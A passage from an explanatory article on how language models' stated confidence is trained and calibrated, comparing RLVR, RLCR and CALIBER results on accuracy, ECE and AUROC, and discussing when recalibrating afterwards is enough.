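Confidence that transfers badly may depend on what the model has learned to predict. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this with ten fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, so the researchers could read off the probability of every option. For each question they computed the model's accuracy, which is the probability it gives to the right option, and its consistency:

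$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that puts 97% on one of four options, and 1% on each of the rest, has a consistency of about 0.88 whether that option is right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.97 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

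Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy from the question alone, then tested it on topics left out of the training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

Much of the improvement came from predicting consistency. On new medical topics, one model's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy, and was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the new problems closely resembled the training problems, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence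 was closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training questions and closer to consistency on those that didn't.

The results suggest that a model learns from training to estimate how consistent its answers are, which it can do for any question, and learns from the labels which familiar kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Consistency is a useful guide to accuracy because competent models usually settle on the right answer, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also points to a limit on transfer, citing early evidence from Cacioli that models' ability to judge their own answers varies from one domain to another.

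Suppose that 90% of a model's settled answers are right in the subjects it trained on, and it learns to give them a confidence of 0.90. In a new subject, where the training text often repeats the same errors, only 60% of its settled answers may be right, but its confidence will still be about 0.90. Asking the model again won't help, because it will repeat its mistakes. The developer needs information from outside the model, such as labelled questions on the subject, a document to check the answers against, or a program that tests them.

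Yax and colleagues didn't test models that reason before answering, and reasoning might expose some consistent errors. Yu and colleagues' method might reduce these errors too, because it trains the model to vary its wrong answers. The method still needs labels to identify wrong answers, so it is unclear how well it would work on errors unlike those in the training data.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

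The RLCR formula implies that accuracy and calibration don't conflict for a model that maximises the reward perfectly, but actual training stops well short of that. The added term also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under RLVR, but by only 0.03 under RLCR, where the expected reward is $p^2$.

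In most experiments, restoring calibration lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. Wu and colleagues' model got 39.5% of very hard maths problems right, compared with 36.1% for one trained on correctness alone. Yu and colleagues' models lost at most two points of accuracy on average compared with RLVR, though one lost almost four points on the dataset it trained on. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained for agreement alone, accuracy on that dataset fell to about 3%.

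Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give the most controlled comparison in *CALIBER*. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on the same maths problems with several kinds of calibration reward. Their own method has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it predicts the share of its attempts that will succeed, and after answering, it predicts whether that answer is right. The table shows the larger model's results on familiar maths problems and on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, using the confidence stated after the answer.

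| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, GPQA | ECE, GPQA | AUROC, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 0.137 | 54.0% | 0.248 | 0.63 |
| RLVR | 83.3% | 0.162 | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 42.8% | 0.130 | 0.62 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.73 |

Compared with RLVR, both calibration methods lowered accuracy on maths by less than two points, but RLCR lowered accuracy on GPQA by 17 points and left the model less accurate than before training. The GPQA drop may be particular to one training run, since the smaller model was equally accurate on GPQA with RLCR and RLVR. When Damani and colleagues began by training their maths model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% in the base model, although its calibration on those tasks was the best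 of all the versions. A developer who trains for calibration therefore has to check accuracy on tasks outside the training set.

Finlay and colleagues' results also show the risk of targeting ECE alone. One method they compared, which asks for confidence only before reasoning, reached an ECE of 0.023 on maths with the larger model. But its AUROC was 0.51 because, like model A, it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer.

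### When recalibration afterwards is enough

A developer can avoid any risk to accuracy by leaving the model unchanged and recalibrating a signal it already produces. This is enough if the signal ranks answers well and the developer has labelled examples similar to the questions users will ask. The token probabilities of Damani and colleagues' RLVR model rank answers well on HotpotQA. A company that uses a model to sort its own support requests can usually get suitable labelled examples and repeat the recalibration whenever the requests change.

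Recalibration can't fix the RLVR model's stated confidence, because its AUROC of 0.50 means it was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The developer needs another signal, but getting one doesn't have to involve retraining the model. Agreement among samples may work, though it requires generating several answers, and so may a separate classifier trained on labelled answers.

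Direct training is easier to justify when a provider serves many customers whose questions it can't label, wants a confidence estimate from a single response, and has found that existing signals rank answers poorly on new tasks. RLCR and CALIBER improved stated confidence on most of the new tasks in these experiments, although none of the models had more than 30 billion parameters. The remaining errors were often large. On SimpleQA, the lowest ECE Finlay and colleagues obtained with any method was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. A customer with questions that far from the training data would still have to recalibrate the model on labelled examples of its own.
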